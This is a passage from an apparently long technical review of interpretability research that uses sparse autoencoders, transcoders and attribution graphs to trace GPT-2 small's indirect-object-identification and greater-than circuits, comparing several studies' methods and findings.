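The design also bypasses most of what makes IOI interesting. Both prompts repeat "Alice" in the same places, so a feature that marks the repetition, or the location of S1, should have about the same strength in both runs, and the difference in the formula will be close to zero. The experiment is therefore unlikely to select a feature for the position signal, even if the dictionary contains a perfect one. Because each edit applies to a single layer, the results also don't show how one feature feeds another,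 which Cunningham and colleagues named as a goal for later work.

### Three features in layer 5

Kissane and colleagues first checked which of their GPT-2 small dictionaries preserve the information the task needs. For each layer, they replaced the attention output with its reconstruction and measured the logit difference. It stayed roughly the same in layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in the last three layers, but the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was also fairly high there, so the rise doesn't show that the reconstructions are accurate. They suspect that these dictionaries lack features for the negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit.

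These results limited the study to part of the circuit. The dictionaries were good enough for the previous-token heads (layers 2 and 4) and the induction heads (mainly layers 5 and 6), but not for the S-inhibition heads or the name movers. Kissane and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the middle layers use general features such as "this token is a duplicate", while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. Any single name is rare in the training text, so an SAE has few examples to learn its feature from.

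The open question concerned the induction heads. Wang and colleagues had patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from prompts with a different position signal. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference they got by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8%. These heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name and almost nothing about which name it is.

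"Position" could mean several things. Wang and colleagues guessed that it meant the distance between S1 and S2, while *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of the signal as an instruction to avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence.

Kissane and colleagues split the layer 5 attention output at S2 into features plus an error term. They set each feature's strength to zero in turn, leaving everything else unchanged, including the error term, and recorded the change in logit difference. Hundreds of features were active at S2 on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had a comparatively minor effect, so the dictionary missed little that mattered here. The same three features stood out when the researchers used path patching to change only what reached the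 values of the S-inhibition heads, so the features act along the route that the reference circuit predicts.

The order of the names determines which of the three features matters. IOI prompts come in two templates, which researchers call ABBA and BABA after the order of the names in the completed sentence.

| Template | Example | Earlier "John" | Layer 5 features that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
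| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | after "and" | 44256 |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | before "and" | 7515 and 27535 |

Kissane and colleagues then looked at the text that activated each feature most strongly. All three features are active on tokens that have occurred before. Feature 44256 is active when the earlier occurrence came after "and", and the other two when it came before "and". This suggested that the position signal carries information to later heads about which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

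All three features come mainly from head 5.5, one of the circuit's induction heads. The head attends to the token after S1 on both templates, so its attention pattern alone would not have revealed the difference between the features. On BABA prompts, that token is "and". Induction heads copy what they attend to, so the feature for "previously stood before 'and'" may be little more than the head's usual output, which records that "and" followed S1. On ABBA prompts, the head attends to "went", so any information about the "and" two tokens earlier must already have reached that position. This is an inference from the circuit that nobody has tested directly, but it would help explain how an induction head can supply a position signal.

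Similar features turned up in two other layers, although Kissane and colleagues had looked there only for the features with the largest causal effect. In layer 6 they found two features for tokens that had previously come before "and", one of them specific to names. In layer 3, which contains a duplicate-token head, they found a feature that also responds to "or". It isn't specific to names or to IOI. In one example, it is active on "satellite" after an earlier "or satellite TV provider". (The paper's label for this feature describes an earlier occurrence followed by "and" or "or", but its own examples show the conjunction coming first, so the label seems to be the wrong way round.)

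### Two checks without the dictionary

Ordinary IOI prompts can't distinguish the "and" explanation from the simpler idea of a first and a second name, because all 15 of the templates that Wang and colleagues used join the two names with "and", so the first name is always the one before it. Kissane and colleagues therefore altered the prompts and ran two noising experiments without the SAE. In both, they patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 from an altered prompt into a run on the original.

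In the first experiment, they changed three things at once. They replaced the names with random ones, put filler text such as "It was a nice day" in front of the sentence, and added more filler between S1 and S2. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". They scored the result relative to a run in which the same outputs were set to zero, which amounts to

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}$$

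On this scale, the patched model kept 93% of the logit difference.

Given Wang and colleagues' findings on name identity and longer prefixes, two of the three changes should have made little difference. Only the filler between S1 and S2, which changed the distance between the two mentions, tested something unknown. The small loss is strong evidence against the guess that the signal encodes this distance.

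The second experiment changed a single word, replacing "and" with "alongside". The order of the names stayed the same, so a signal that meant only "first name" or "second name" should have survived intact. Instead, just over 43% of the logit difference remained. Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other replacements:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept, relative to zero ablation |
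|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| , (comma) | 34.5% |
| besides | 33.2% |
| including | 28.9% |

The average is about 42%, so "alongside" is a typical case. Changing one word did far more damage than changing the names, the opening and the spacing together. That is hard to explain unless the outputs of these layers depend heavily on "and".

### What the remaining 43% allows

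The zero point of the scale is somewhat arbitrary, so the 43% doesn't measure how much of the position signal survives without "and". Setting the outputs of two attention layers to zero removes the position information, but it also removes whatever those layers write on every prompt, which is why Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. Outputs from a prompt with no position information might therefore score well above zero.

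Suppose such a prompt kept 40% of the logit difference. If the scale were reset so that 40% counted as zero, the "alongside" result would drop from 43% to 5%, and the first experiment's result from 93% to 88%. The "and" explanation would then be nearly complete. If the uninformative prompt kept nothing, the 43% would reflect real information that doesn't depend on "and". One way to test which case is closer to the truth would be to patch in outputs from prompts with three different names, which Wang and colleagues used for their mean ablations.

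Some of the remainder may also come from the replacements. "Plus", which is close in meaning to "and", preserves the most. The layer 3 feature that responds to "or" also suggests that the model tracks a broader class of joining words. "Including" preserves the least, but "Mary including John went to the store" is an odd sentence, and outputs from it might disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to position.

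Kissane and colleagues say they falsified the alternative that the signal is a general marker of order. They did rule it out as the whole explanation, because more than half of the logit difference was lost even though the order of the names never changed. But a weaker signal for order could still exist alongside the one for "and". Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support their hypothesis that the signal is "solely determined" by position relative to "and".

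The duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 probably don't account for the remainder, because they were intact in every run, including the one that defines zero. For the same reason, both percentages measure only what layers 5 and 6 add. If the duplicate-token heads encode position in some other way, neither experiment would show it.

### How the signal raises attention to the correct name

Wang and colleagues named the S-inhibition heads for reducing the name movers' attention to S1. But because a head's attention weights sum to one, lowering the score for "John" and raising the score for "Mary" both shift attention from "John" to "Mary". The attention weights alone therefore can't show which of these the S-inhibition heads do.

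Kissane and colleagues looked at the attention scores before the model turns them into weights. They followed a single path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 into the query of name mover 9.9. The path's contribution to the score for a given name is, leaving out normalization,

$$s = x_{\text{attn}}\, W_{OV}^{8.6}\, W_{QK}^{9.9}\, x_{\text{resid}}^{T}$$

Here $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the layer 5 attention output and $x_{\text{resid}}$ is the residual stream at the name. The first matrix describes how head 8.6 transforms what it copies, and the second describes how head 9.9 matches queries with keys. Both activations are sums of features plus an error, so multiplying out the product gives a separate contribution for every pair of features. The researchers could use the weights of head 8.6 directly, so they did not have to rely on the poor dictionaries for layers 7 and 8.

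They applied this to the second name in the prompt, which comes right after "and". On the key side, two residual-stream features for names that follow "and" mattered most. The query side had the three layer 5 features from before and a fourth, 3047, which is another feature for duplicates that followed "and". The eight pairs of these query and key features explained 62% of the variance in the contributions across 100 prompts. All the terms involving a reconstruction error explained only about 15%.

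On ABBA prompts, the name after "and" is the repeated one, "John", and the pairs lower its score, which matches the inhibition described in the reference circuit. On BABA prompts, the name after "and" is "Mary", the correct answer, and the pairs raise its score. Part of the signal on BABA prompts therefore amounts to "attend to the name after 'and'". The heads partly work by boosting the correct name, so their original label covers only part of what they do.

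This analysis explains the attention scores themselves, so it shows a connection that attribution with frozen attention patterns cannot. However, it covers only one combination of heads, and it adds up contributions to a score without testing whether removing a pair changes the model's answer.

More recent work by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) supports the circuit's connections but does not confirm what Kissane and colleagues found the signal to represent. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into small components that each read one direction and write another, and jointly learned a set of activation features that determine when each component is active. Without any circuit labels, they found an induction component in head 5.5 and a duplicate-name component in head 3.0, both among the strongest inputs to head 8.6. When they deleted one query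 component and one key component from head 8.6, its attention to S2 fell substantially. But they describe the components that receive these inputs in terms of names and repetition, not "and". One component in head 5.5 represents only "token following a name", which they consider too coarse.

### How much the finding supports

The "and" result is the strongest case of learned features adding something to a known circuit. Wang and colleagues had studied the position signal without identifying it, so the SAE was not just reproducing a known answer. The dictionaries were trained on general text, and the features stood out because removing them changed the model's output. From these features, the researchers drew an explanation specific enough to be proved wrong, then tested it with experiments that don't depend on the SAE being right. Ge and colleagues (2024) independently found features related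 to "and" on the same task. In principle, someone could have run the "alongside" experiment in 2022 without a dictionary, but the SAE was useful because it suggested which word to change.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows why these tests matter. The audit split 300 IOI prompts by whether GPT-2 small got them right and looked for layer 8 features that differed between the two groups. The top feature had a label about cryptographic keys. It was almost inactive unless the object in the prompt was "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3% of those prompts, compared with 7.5% of the others. Removing the feature slightly lowered accuracy on those prompts, from 6.7% to 4.4%, whereas accuracy should have risen if the feature was interfering with the task. When the researchers generated the prompts again with five random seeds, the high failure rate persisted, but this feature ranked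 first in only one of the five runs. They had picked it by correlation, whereas Kissane and colleagues picked theirs by causal effect.

Kissane and colleagues describe their reading of the hand-picked features as "shallow investigations", and a short phrase may not capture everything a feature responds to. Removing features one at a time can also miss redundant features, just as removing heads one at a time can miss redundant heads. The three selected features passed a threshold of 0.2, which is small compared with the drop of about 4.5 in logit difference that Wang and colleagues produced by inverting the position signal. Removing single features shows only that they are part of the signal. A stricter test would measure how much of the signal they account for by swapping the "before" features for the "after" features at S2 and checking how close the logit difference comes to the −0.99 that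 the inverted signal gave.

These results are also limited to GPT-2 small. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied IOI in three models with about a billion active parameters and found that they rely on different heads. In one, removing the previous-token heads cut accuracy by 82 percentage points, while removing the heads that looked like name movers raised it by 7. In OLMo, the heads that matter attend to the repeated name and lower its logit directly. A model that solves the task this way may not need a signal that steers name movers, even if it tracks "and".

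## Tracing feature graphs for indirect object identification

Removing a feature can show that it matters, but not which earlier features produce it or which later ones depend on it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced these connections through all of GPT-2 small, from the words of an IOI prompt to the predicted name, and compared the result with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand.

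### How the graph is built

Ge and colleagues trained an SAE on the word embeddings and on the output of each attention layer, and a transcoder for each MLP layer. The SAEs and transcoders have 24,576 features each, and the training data was general web text. Together they cover everything that writes to the residual stream, so the stream at any token is a sum:

$$x = \sum_{S}\Big(\sum_i f_i^{S}\, d_i^{S} + \varepsilon^{S}\Big) + p$$

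Here $S$ runs over the dictionaries in earlier layers, $f_i$ is a feature's strength, $d_i$ is the direction it writes (its decoder vector), $\varepsilon$ is a dictionary's reconstruction error, and $p$ is the position embedding.

Each node in the graph is a feature that is active at a particular token. An edge gives the amount that one unit of an earlier feature $v$ adds to a later feature $u$. Within a token, it is the product of $v$'s decoder vector and $u$'s encoder vector $e_u$, as in the transcoder formula of Dunefsky and colleagues. Between tokens, information has to pass through an attention head. If head $h$ gives token $j$ a weight of $A^h_{ij}$ when it attends from token $i$, the edge through that head is

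$$k_{v \to u} = A^h_{ij}\; e_u^{T}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_v$$

The two matrices describe what the head reads and what it writes. Every feature's strength then follows from its inputs:

$$a_u = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{v} k_{v \to u}\, a_v\Big)$$

The graph is linear apart from the ReLU, which only switches features off, because Ge and colleagues hold the attention weights and the layer normalization scaling constant at their values from the model's run on the prompt. Earlier methods had to approximate each MLP layer by its response to small changes. Transcoders make this approximation unnecessary, but the edges then describe the transcoders rather than the original MLP layers.

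### Pruning the graph

On general text, about 1,850 of these attention and MLP features are active per token, so a 14-token IOI prompt gives roughly 26,000 nodes. To reduce this number, Ge and colleagues first delete all the error terms, because nobody can interpret them, even though they are known to help the model's performance. They then score every remaining node by its contribution to the output $t$ that they want to explain, such as the logit for "Mary":

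$$\text{attr}_v = a_v\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

The standard approach computes all the scores in one backward pass and then drops nodes that score below a threshold $\tau$. In Hierarchical Attribution, Ge and colleagues instead remove each node during the backward pass, as soon as it scores below $\tau$. The scores of nodes closer to the input therefore exclude any effect that passes through a removed node.

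Suppose feature U adds 1 to the logit for "Mary", and this is the sum of +10 from feature V and −9 from feature W. With a threshold of 2, the standard method drops U but keeps V, which scores 10 even though it affects the output only through U. Hierarchical Attribution drops U first, which reduces V's score to zero, and then drops V as well.

Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds. They measured faithfulness by how much of the logit each graph recovered, and Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more for a given number of remaining nodes. They calculated this recovery without running a pruned model, because the output's value in such a graph equals the sum of the scores of its starting nodes (the word and position embeddings). The calculation therefore can't trigger the backup heads that complicate ablation experiments.

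The calculation takes the full model's attention weights as given, so a pruned graph can recover the whole logit without containing any of the features that determined those weights. The published algorithm also drops every node with a negative score, because $\tau$ is positive. Features that mainly lower the logit for "Mary", as the negative name movers do, therefore can't appear in a graph that explains this logit.

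### What fixed attention leaves out

Holding attention patterns fixed is a serious problem for IOI because the circuit selects a name mainly through where the name movers attend. The resulting graph has a strong path from the "Mary" token to the "Mary" logit, but it leaves out the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries. The path is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John".

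In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier graph of this prompt had a strong edge from the first "Sally" straight to the output, but it didn't show why the model had attended to that token.

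Ge and colleagues deal with this in a second step. Like Kissane and colleagues in their analysis of head 9.9, they split a head's attention score into a contribution from every pair of features:

$$s^{h}_{ij} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} f_{i,p}\, f_{j,q}\;\big(d_p^{T}\, W_Q^{h\,T} W_K^{h}\, d_q\big)$$

Feature $p$ is active at the attending token $i$ and feature $q$ at the attended token $j$. The formula leaves out errors, positions and biases. After tracing the output back with attention fixed, they choose the heads that matter, find the feature pairs that contribute most to each head's score, and trace those features back. They can repeat this for other heads they find along the way.

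A simpler case is the prompt "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM". At the second "Web", induction head 5.1 attends to the first "M". The feature pairs that contribute most match a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a feature at "M" that represents "the previous token was 'Web'". The feature at "M" comes mainly from head 2.2, which is also a previous-token head in the IOI circuit.

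A list of top pairs can still be misleading, because the softmax that turns scores into weights compares them across tokens. In GPT-2 small, the weights that a head gives to the two names satisfy

$$\log\frac{A_{\text{Mary}}}{A_{\text{John}}} = \frac{s_{\text{Mary}} - s_{\text{John}}}{8}$$

where 8 is the square root of the 64 dimensions in a head's queries and keys. A pair that adds 10 to both scores could be at the top of both lists and have no effect on the choice between the names. Such pairs do occur. In a variant of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads have a general tendency to attend to names. They acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain the competition between tokens, and that finding inhibitory effects still takes manual inspection. For IOI, a researcher would need to compare the lists for both names.

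### Agreement with the head-level circuit

Ge and colleagues applied the whole procedure to two prompts, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with the first two names swapped. They report "strong consistency" with the circuit found from attention heads. The table compares the heads they list with the reference circuit.

| Class | Reference circuit | Ge and colleagues | Their name for the features |
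|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | Preceding |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | none | |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | Association |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 | Name Mover |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none | |
| Backup name mover | eight heads | none | |

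Seven of the ten heads found by tracing feature graphs are among the reference circuit's 26 heads, all in the expected class. The other three are not, though 4.1 may be a misprint for 4.11, which is. The sequence of stages matches better than the individual heads do. Information moves from previous-token heads to induction heads, then to S-inhibition heads and name movers. This is stricter agreement than O'Neill and Bui's matching lists, because the features at one stage feed those at the next.

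Some of the missing heads are easy to explain. Backup name movers contribute little while the regular ones are working, and the pruning rule excludes features with a negative score. The absence of duplicate-token heads is harder to explain, as is the absence of 8.6, the S-inhibition head through which Kissane and colleagues traced their "and" features to name mover 9.9.

Ge and colleagues' SAEs may have helped in the middle layers. Kissane and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed layers 7 and 8 poorly on IOI prompts. On general text, Ge and colleagues' SAEs for these layers use 103 and 122 features per token, while most of Kissane and colleagues' SAEs use about 20 or fewer. Using more features generally makes reconstruction easier. But Ge and colleagues don't report how well their SAEs reconstruct IOI prompts, and their graph omits whatever the SAEs miss.

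### How the order of the names changes the features

The answer to both prompts is "Mary", and Ge and colleagues found largely the same heads for both, but the features that lead to the answer differ.

When the prompt begins with the repeated name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ... to"), the correct name comes right after "and". A feature at "Mary" encodes both the name and the fact that the previous token was "and". Ge and colleagues call it a Consecutive Entity feature because it marks the second item in a phrase like "A and B". At the second "John", an induction feature indicates that "and" followed the earlier "John". The final "to" receives this information through an Association feature, which matches the Consecutive Entity feature in the name movers. The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

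When the prompt begins with the correct name ("When Mary and John went to the store, John ..."), this route would lead to "John". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it also can't mark "Mary" as the name before "and". According to Ge and colleagues, the name movers instead match a vaguer Centered Entity feature, which is active on the first mention of a name or object that seems important. The second "John" has a feature for having appeared in an "A and B" phrase. This feature favours the one for the central entity and suppresses the Association feature for the name after "and".

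Ge and colleagues also found features that could explain how induction head 5.5, which attends to "went" on prompts of this kind, picks up information about the earlier "and". These features draw on several preceding tokens, mainly "and", and indicate that an "A and B" phrase has just occurred. Ge and colleagues found this route by attribution but didn't test it by removing the features.

Ge and colleagues' statement that the two circuits consist of "completely different SAE features" is too strong. Their appendix lists features that play the same role in both, including those for the individual words and for "the previous token was 'John'". The circuits differ in the features that select the name. Ge and colleagues also call their interpretation non-rigorous, and they base it on one prompt of each kind.

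### Tracing the circuit without a dictionary

To find out what the dictionaries contribute, it helps to see how much of the circuit other methods can recover without them. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced IOI in GPT-2 small using only the model's own weights. They combined each head's query and key matrices into one matrix $\Omega$ and applied a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. Leaving out a small adjustment for biases, this gives 64 contributions to each attention score:

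$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i^{T}u_k)(v_k^{T}x_j)$$

Each term measures one direction $u_k$ at the attending token and one direction $v_k$ at the attended token, weighted by $\sigma_k$. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 or fewer terms remain, and often only two or three. They then look for the earlier heads that write most strongly in the remaining directions and repeat the process for those heads.

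Without the filtering, most earlier heads seemed to influence the name movers. With it, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out as an input to both 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared as inputs to 9.9. Franco and Crovella therefore recovered the connection that a graph with fixed attention misses, using one forward pass per prompt and no trained features.

Franco and Crovella ran the trace on 256 prompts and kept the connections that appeared more than 170 times. This left 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in the known circuit that the method could have found, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. Backup and negative name movers can't appear because the trace runs backwards from the name movers. By the same count, Ge and colleagues' list has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.44, but it comes from two prompts, so the scores are hardly comparable. Franco and Crovella's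 score also benefits from starting with the three known name movers. If all three passed the frequency filter, the method itself found 8 of the remaining 13 heads.

Unlike Ge and colleagues, they tested their edges by intervention. They subtracted a signal from the residual stream, either where a head wrote it or only where a later head read it, and measured the change in logit difference. Nearly all the edges they tested lowered performance when removed and raised it when strengthened. The exceptions included some of the signals into name mover 9.6. Removing them reduced the head's attention as expected but improved the model's performance. The method ignores MLP layers and negative contributions to attention scores, so it could miss part of how the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John".

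This early version mostly left the signals unnamed. For head 9.9, the strength of the signal at the attended token separated names from other words, which explains why the head attends to a name but not which name it attends to. The later method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) starts from whichever components directly affect the answer and doesn't need a list of name movers. It also accounts for competition between tokens by selecting signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. A language model then describes each signal from examples of general text where the signal is strong.

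In GPT-2 small, the traced circuits fell into two clean groups by the order of the names, with no clear subgroups for the 15 sentence templates. Head 9.9 received very different inputs in the two groups. For the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 matched the two signals. When the correct name came first, the labels were vaguer and described words that complete or repeat a structure.

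This closely matches what Ge and colleagues found, including the asymmetry between the two name orders. It strengthens the case that the difference is real and not a product of the SAEs, and it shows that finding the difference doesn't require a learned dictionary, at least with the methods of 2026. The labels are less certain than the grouping. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Pythia-160M grouped mainly by wording instead of name order, so the distinction may not matter as much in other models.

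### Attribution graphs of 2025 and 2026

Attribution graphs became much more common after Ameisen and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders in 2025, but no one seems to have published an analysis of IOI using these newer graphs. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind lists replications on several tasks, including greater-than in GPT-2 and two-step factual recall in Gemma 2, but none on IOI. The review also reports that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Some of these may well be for IOI prompts, but a graph alone doesn't show whether the circuit matches the known one.

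The standard version of these graphs keeps attention fixed, so it is understandable that it omits IOI. Kamath and colleagues added attention tracing in July 2025, using the same split into feature pairs as Ge and colleagues. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to identify which heads need explaining. This is difficult with transcoders alone, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore place an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They had also tried SAEs on attention outputs, as Ge and colleagues did, but errors built up across the layers until they dominated the attributions. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the error terms.

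Kamath and colleagues' case studies cover induction, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and checking whether statements are correct. In the induction example, "Aunt Sally", they removed features for the names of aunts and uncles from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. A similar experiment on IOI would remove the features for "name after 'and'" only where the name movers compute their keys.

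Other work has made attention itself sparse. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines learned attention units with transcoders and Ge and colleagues' pairwise scores. This gave a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model, but that model was too weak to show more interesting behaviour. Neuronpedia now offers graphs with these attention units for Qwen3-1.7B, a much more capable model, and illustrates them with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The same tools could therefore be used to build an IOI graph for Qwen3-1.7B, but nobody has mapped that model's IOI circuit in as much detail as GPT-2 small's.

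### Prompts without a known circuit

David Udell and a co-author tried to explain GPT-2 small's behaviour on prompts for which they had no known circuit. They re-implemented the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which uses gradients to estimate how features affect one another. They scored each SAE feature by its strength multiplied by the gradient of the model's loss, kept the highest-scoring features in each part of each layer, and estimated the edges between them. They reasoned that if the last feature before the output doesn't make sense, the rest of the graph can't explain much either.

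| Prompt | Model's top prediction | Tokens promoted by the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) (82%) | closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan (81%) | various surnames of Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again (95%) | capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question (6%) | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello (9%) | code |

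They counted two successes, the parenthesis and "question", though the surnames arguably count too. Even in those two cases, the earlier features didn't help. Each final feature had three main inputs, two with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones were the same for both prompts, so they are unlikely to explain why one ends in a parenthesis and the other in "question".

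Udell and his co-author concluded that SAEs trained separately at each point in the model can't be combined into a full explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably needed. They didn't run cross-layer transcoders on the same five prompts, so other explanations are possible. The gradients may have been poor estimates, or the dictionaries may have lacked the right features. The score may also have mattered. Researchers usually measure IOI by the difference between two names' logits, which cancels out anything that favours both names equally. A loss on the correct token doesn't cancel these effects, so features that are useful on almost any prompt can rank highly.

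Knowing the answer probably helped Ge and colleagues, though for these reasons the failure doesn't prove that they succeeded only because they knew it. The attention step requires someone to choose which heads to explain. Kamath and colleagues write that the closest earlier study of IOI, almost certainly Ge and colleagues' paper, took its important heads from the manual analysis, but Ge and colleagues say that they identified the heads in their pruned graph. Either way, they named several groups of features after the known heads, and they selected four groups to interpret from a graph they describe as complicated even after simplification. Someone who expects a previous-token feature, an induction feature and a name mover will recognize them more easily among many candidates.

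The circuit map could not have supplied the Consecutive Entity and Centered Entity features in the same way, because it uses the same heads for both orders and doesn't show which property of "Mary" the name movers match. Kissane and colleagues reached a similar result for names after "and" using different dictionaries, and Franco and colleagues did so without dictionaries. The Centered Entity feature has less support, because Kissane and colleagues analyzed only the name after "and", and the labels that Franco and colleagues obtained for the other order are too general to confirm it. Nobody appears to have removed this feature on prompts that begin with the correct name to test whether the name movers still attend to "Mary".

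## Transcoders on the greater-than circuit

Holding attention patterns fixed does less harm on the greater-than task than on IOI because the heads in the greater-than circuit attend to the start year on every prompt. Only the year they copy and what the MLP layers do with it change from prompt to prompt. Transcoders describe MLP layers, where Hanna and colleagues had located the circuit's main computation, so they should do well on this task. Dunefsky and colleagues tried it in 2024 with one transcoder per layer. In 2025, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The 2024 features resemble the original account much more closely than the 2025 features do, and much of the difference may come from how the researchers chose which features to look at.

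### How much one feature contributes to another

In Dunefsky and colleagues' attribution formula, feature $i$ contributes $z_i \,(f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}} \cdot f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}})$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token. Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the dot product measures how closely the direction that feature $i$ writes matches the direction that feature $j$ reads.

Suppose the stream had three dimensions instead of 768. If feature $i$ writes (2, 1, 0) and feature $j$ reads (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), the connection between them is the dot product, 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. If feature $i$ has a strength of 3, it contributes 2.4. Suppose a second feature contributes −1.1 and feature $j$ has a bias of −0.5. The total is 0.8, which is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and feature $j$ is active with strength 0.8. On another prompt, feature $i$ might have a strength of only 1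 and contribute 0.8. The total would then be −0.8, and feature $j$ would be inactive. The connection is 0.8 on both prompts. Because two features can have a strong connection and never be active together, a researcher still has to look at prompts to learn which connections the model uses.

In the greater-than task, the start year and the prediction are at different tokens, so the information has to pass through an attention head. As in Ge and colleagues' graphs, the head transforms the direction that feature $i$ writes, and its attention weight scales the result. Suppose feature $i$ writes (2, 1, 0) and the head turns this into (1, −1, 1). If feature $j$'s direction is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), the dot product is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0. If feature $i$ has a strength of 3 and the attention weight is 0.5, its contribution to feature $j$ is 3 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5.

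### Features for ranges of years

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single prompt. The most important paths led through features of the MLP 10 transcoder, and those features received input from earlier features through attention head 9.1. Both MLP 10 and head 9.1 belong to the reference circuit.

The connection between head 9.1 and layer 10 doesn't match quite as well. Hanna and colleagues found that head 9.1 matters to the logits directly and as an input to MLP 9, and that MLP 10 depends mainly on the MLP layers before it. In the transcoder graph, head 9.1 feeds layer 10 directly. Both findings can be right because the methods measure different things. Path patching measures how much the answer gets worse when one path carries the wrong year. Attribution measures how much a head adds to a feature, and a large addition may matter little to the answer if other paths carry the same information.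 The transcoders therefore recovered the right head and layer, but agreement is only partial on the strictest standard, which is matching connections.

To see what the layer 10 features do, Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit number. Hanna and colleagues had left out 1700, which GPT-2 reads as a single token, and 1799, which has no valid answer within the century, but a few such prompts in a hundred can't change much. Dunefsky and colleagues then looked for the features whose activation varied most across the prompts, since a feature that is equally active on every prompt can't carry the start year. This filter also guarantees that the selected features depend on the start year, which matters for the comparison with Goodfire's.

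Each leading feature was active for a range of start years and raised the logits of later years. This is close to what Hanna and colleagues had found for neurons. No single feature or neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 33. The cutoff moves because different features are active for different start years, and their sum approximates greater-than.

### Fewer features than neurons, up to a point

If features are the better units, a small number of them should do the work of a larger number of neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by keeping the top $k$ features of the MLP 10 transcoder and setting the rest to zero, then doing the same with the layer's own neurons. They scored both with the probability difference, but they computed the probabilities over the two-digit year tokens alone. These probabilities add up to one, so if the model gives the valid years a total probability of $v$,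 the score is

$$\text{PD} = v - (1 - v) = 2v - 1$$

A model that puts 90% of the probability on valid years scores 0.8. The original metric also counted probability on other words, so these scores aren't comparable with the 0.817 that Hanna and colleagues measured.

With fewer than 24 units, the features do better than the neurons. The transcoder's score then drops sharply, which Dunefsky and colleagues traced to a single feature, number 5315. Even with all its features, the transcoder never reaches the original model's performance. The neurons do, but only because keeping all 3,072 of them leaves the model unchanged. Any imperfect transcoder must therefore do worse than the neurons at some value of $k$, so the informative part of the comparison is at small $k$.

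Why does feature 5315 do so much damage? Dunefsky and colleagues point out that its direct effect on the output is flatter than that of the leading features, raising all the years about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, given how they compute the score. Adding the same amount $c$ to every year's logit changes nothing when the probabilities cover only those years:

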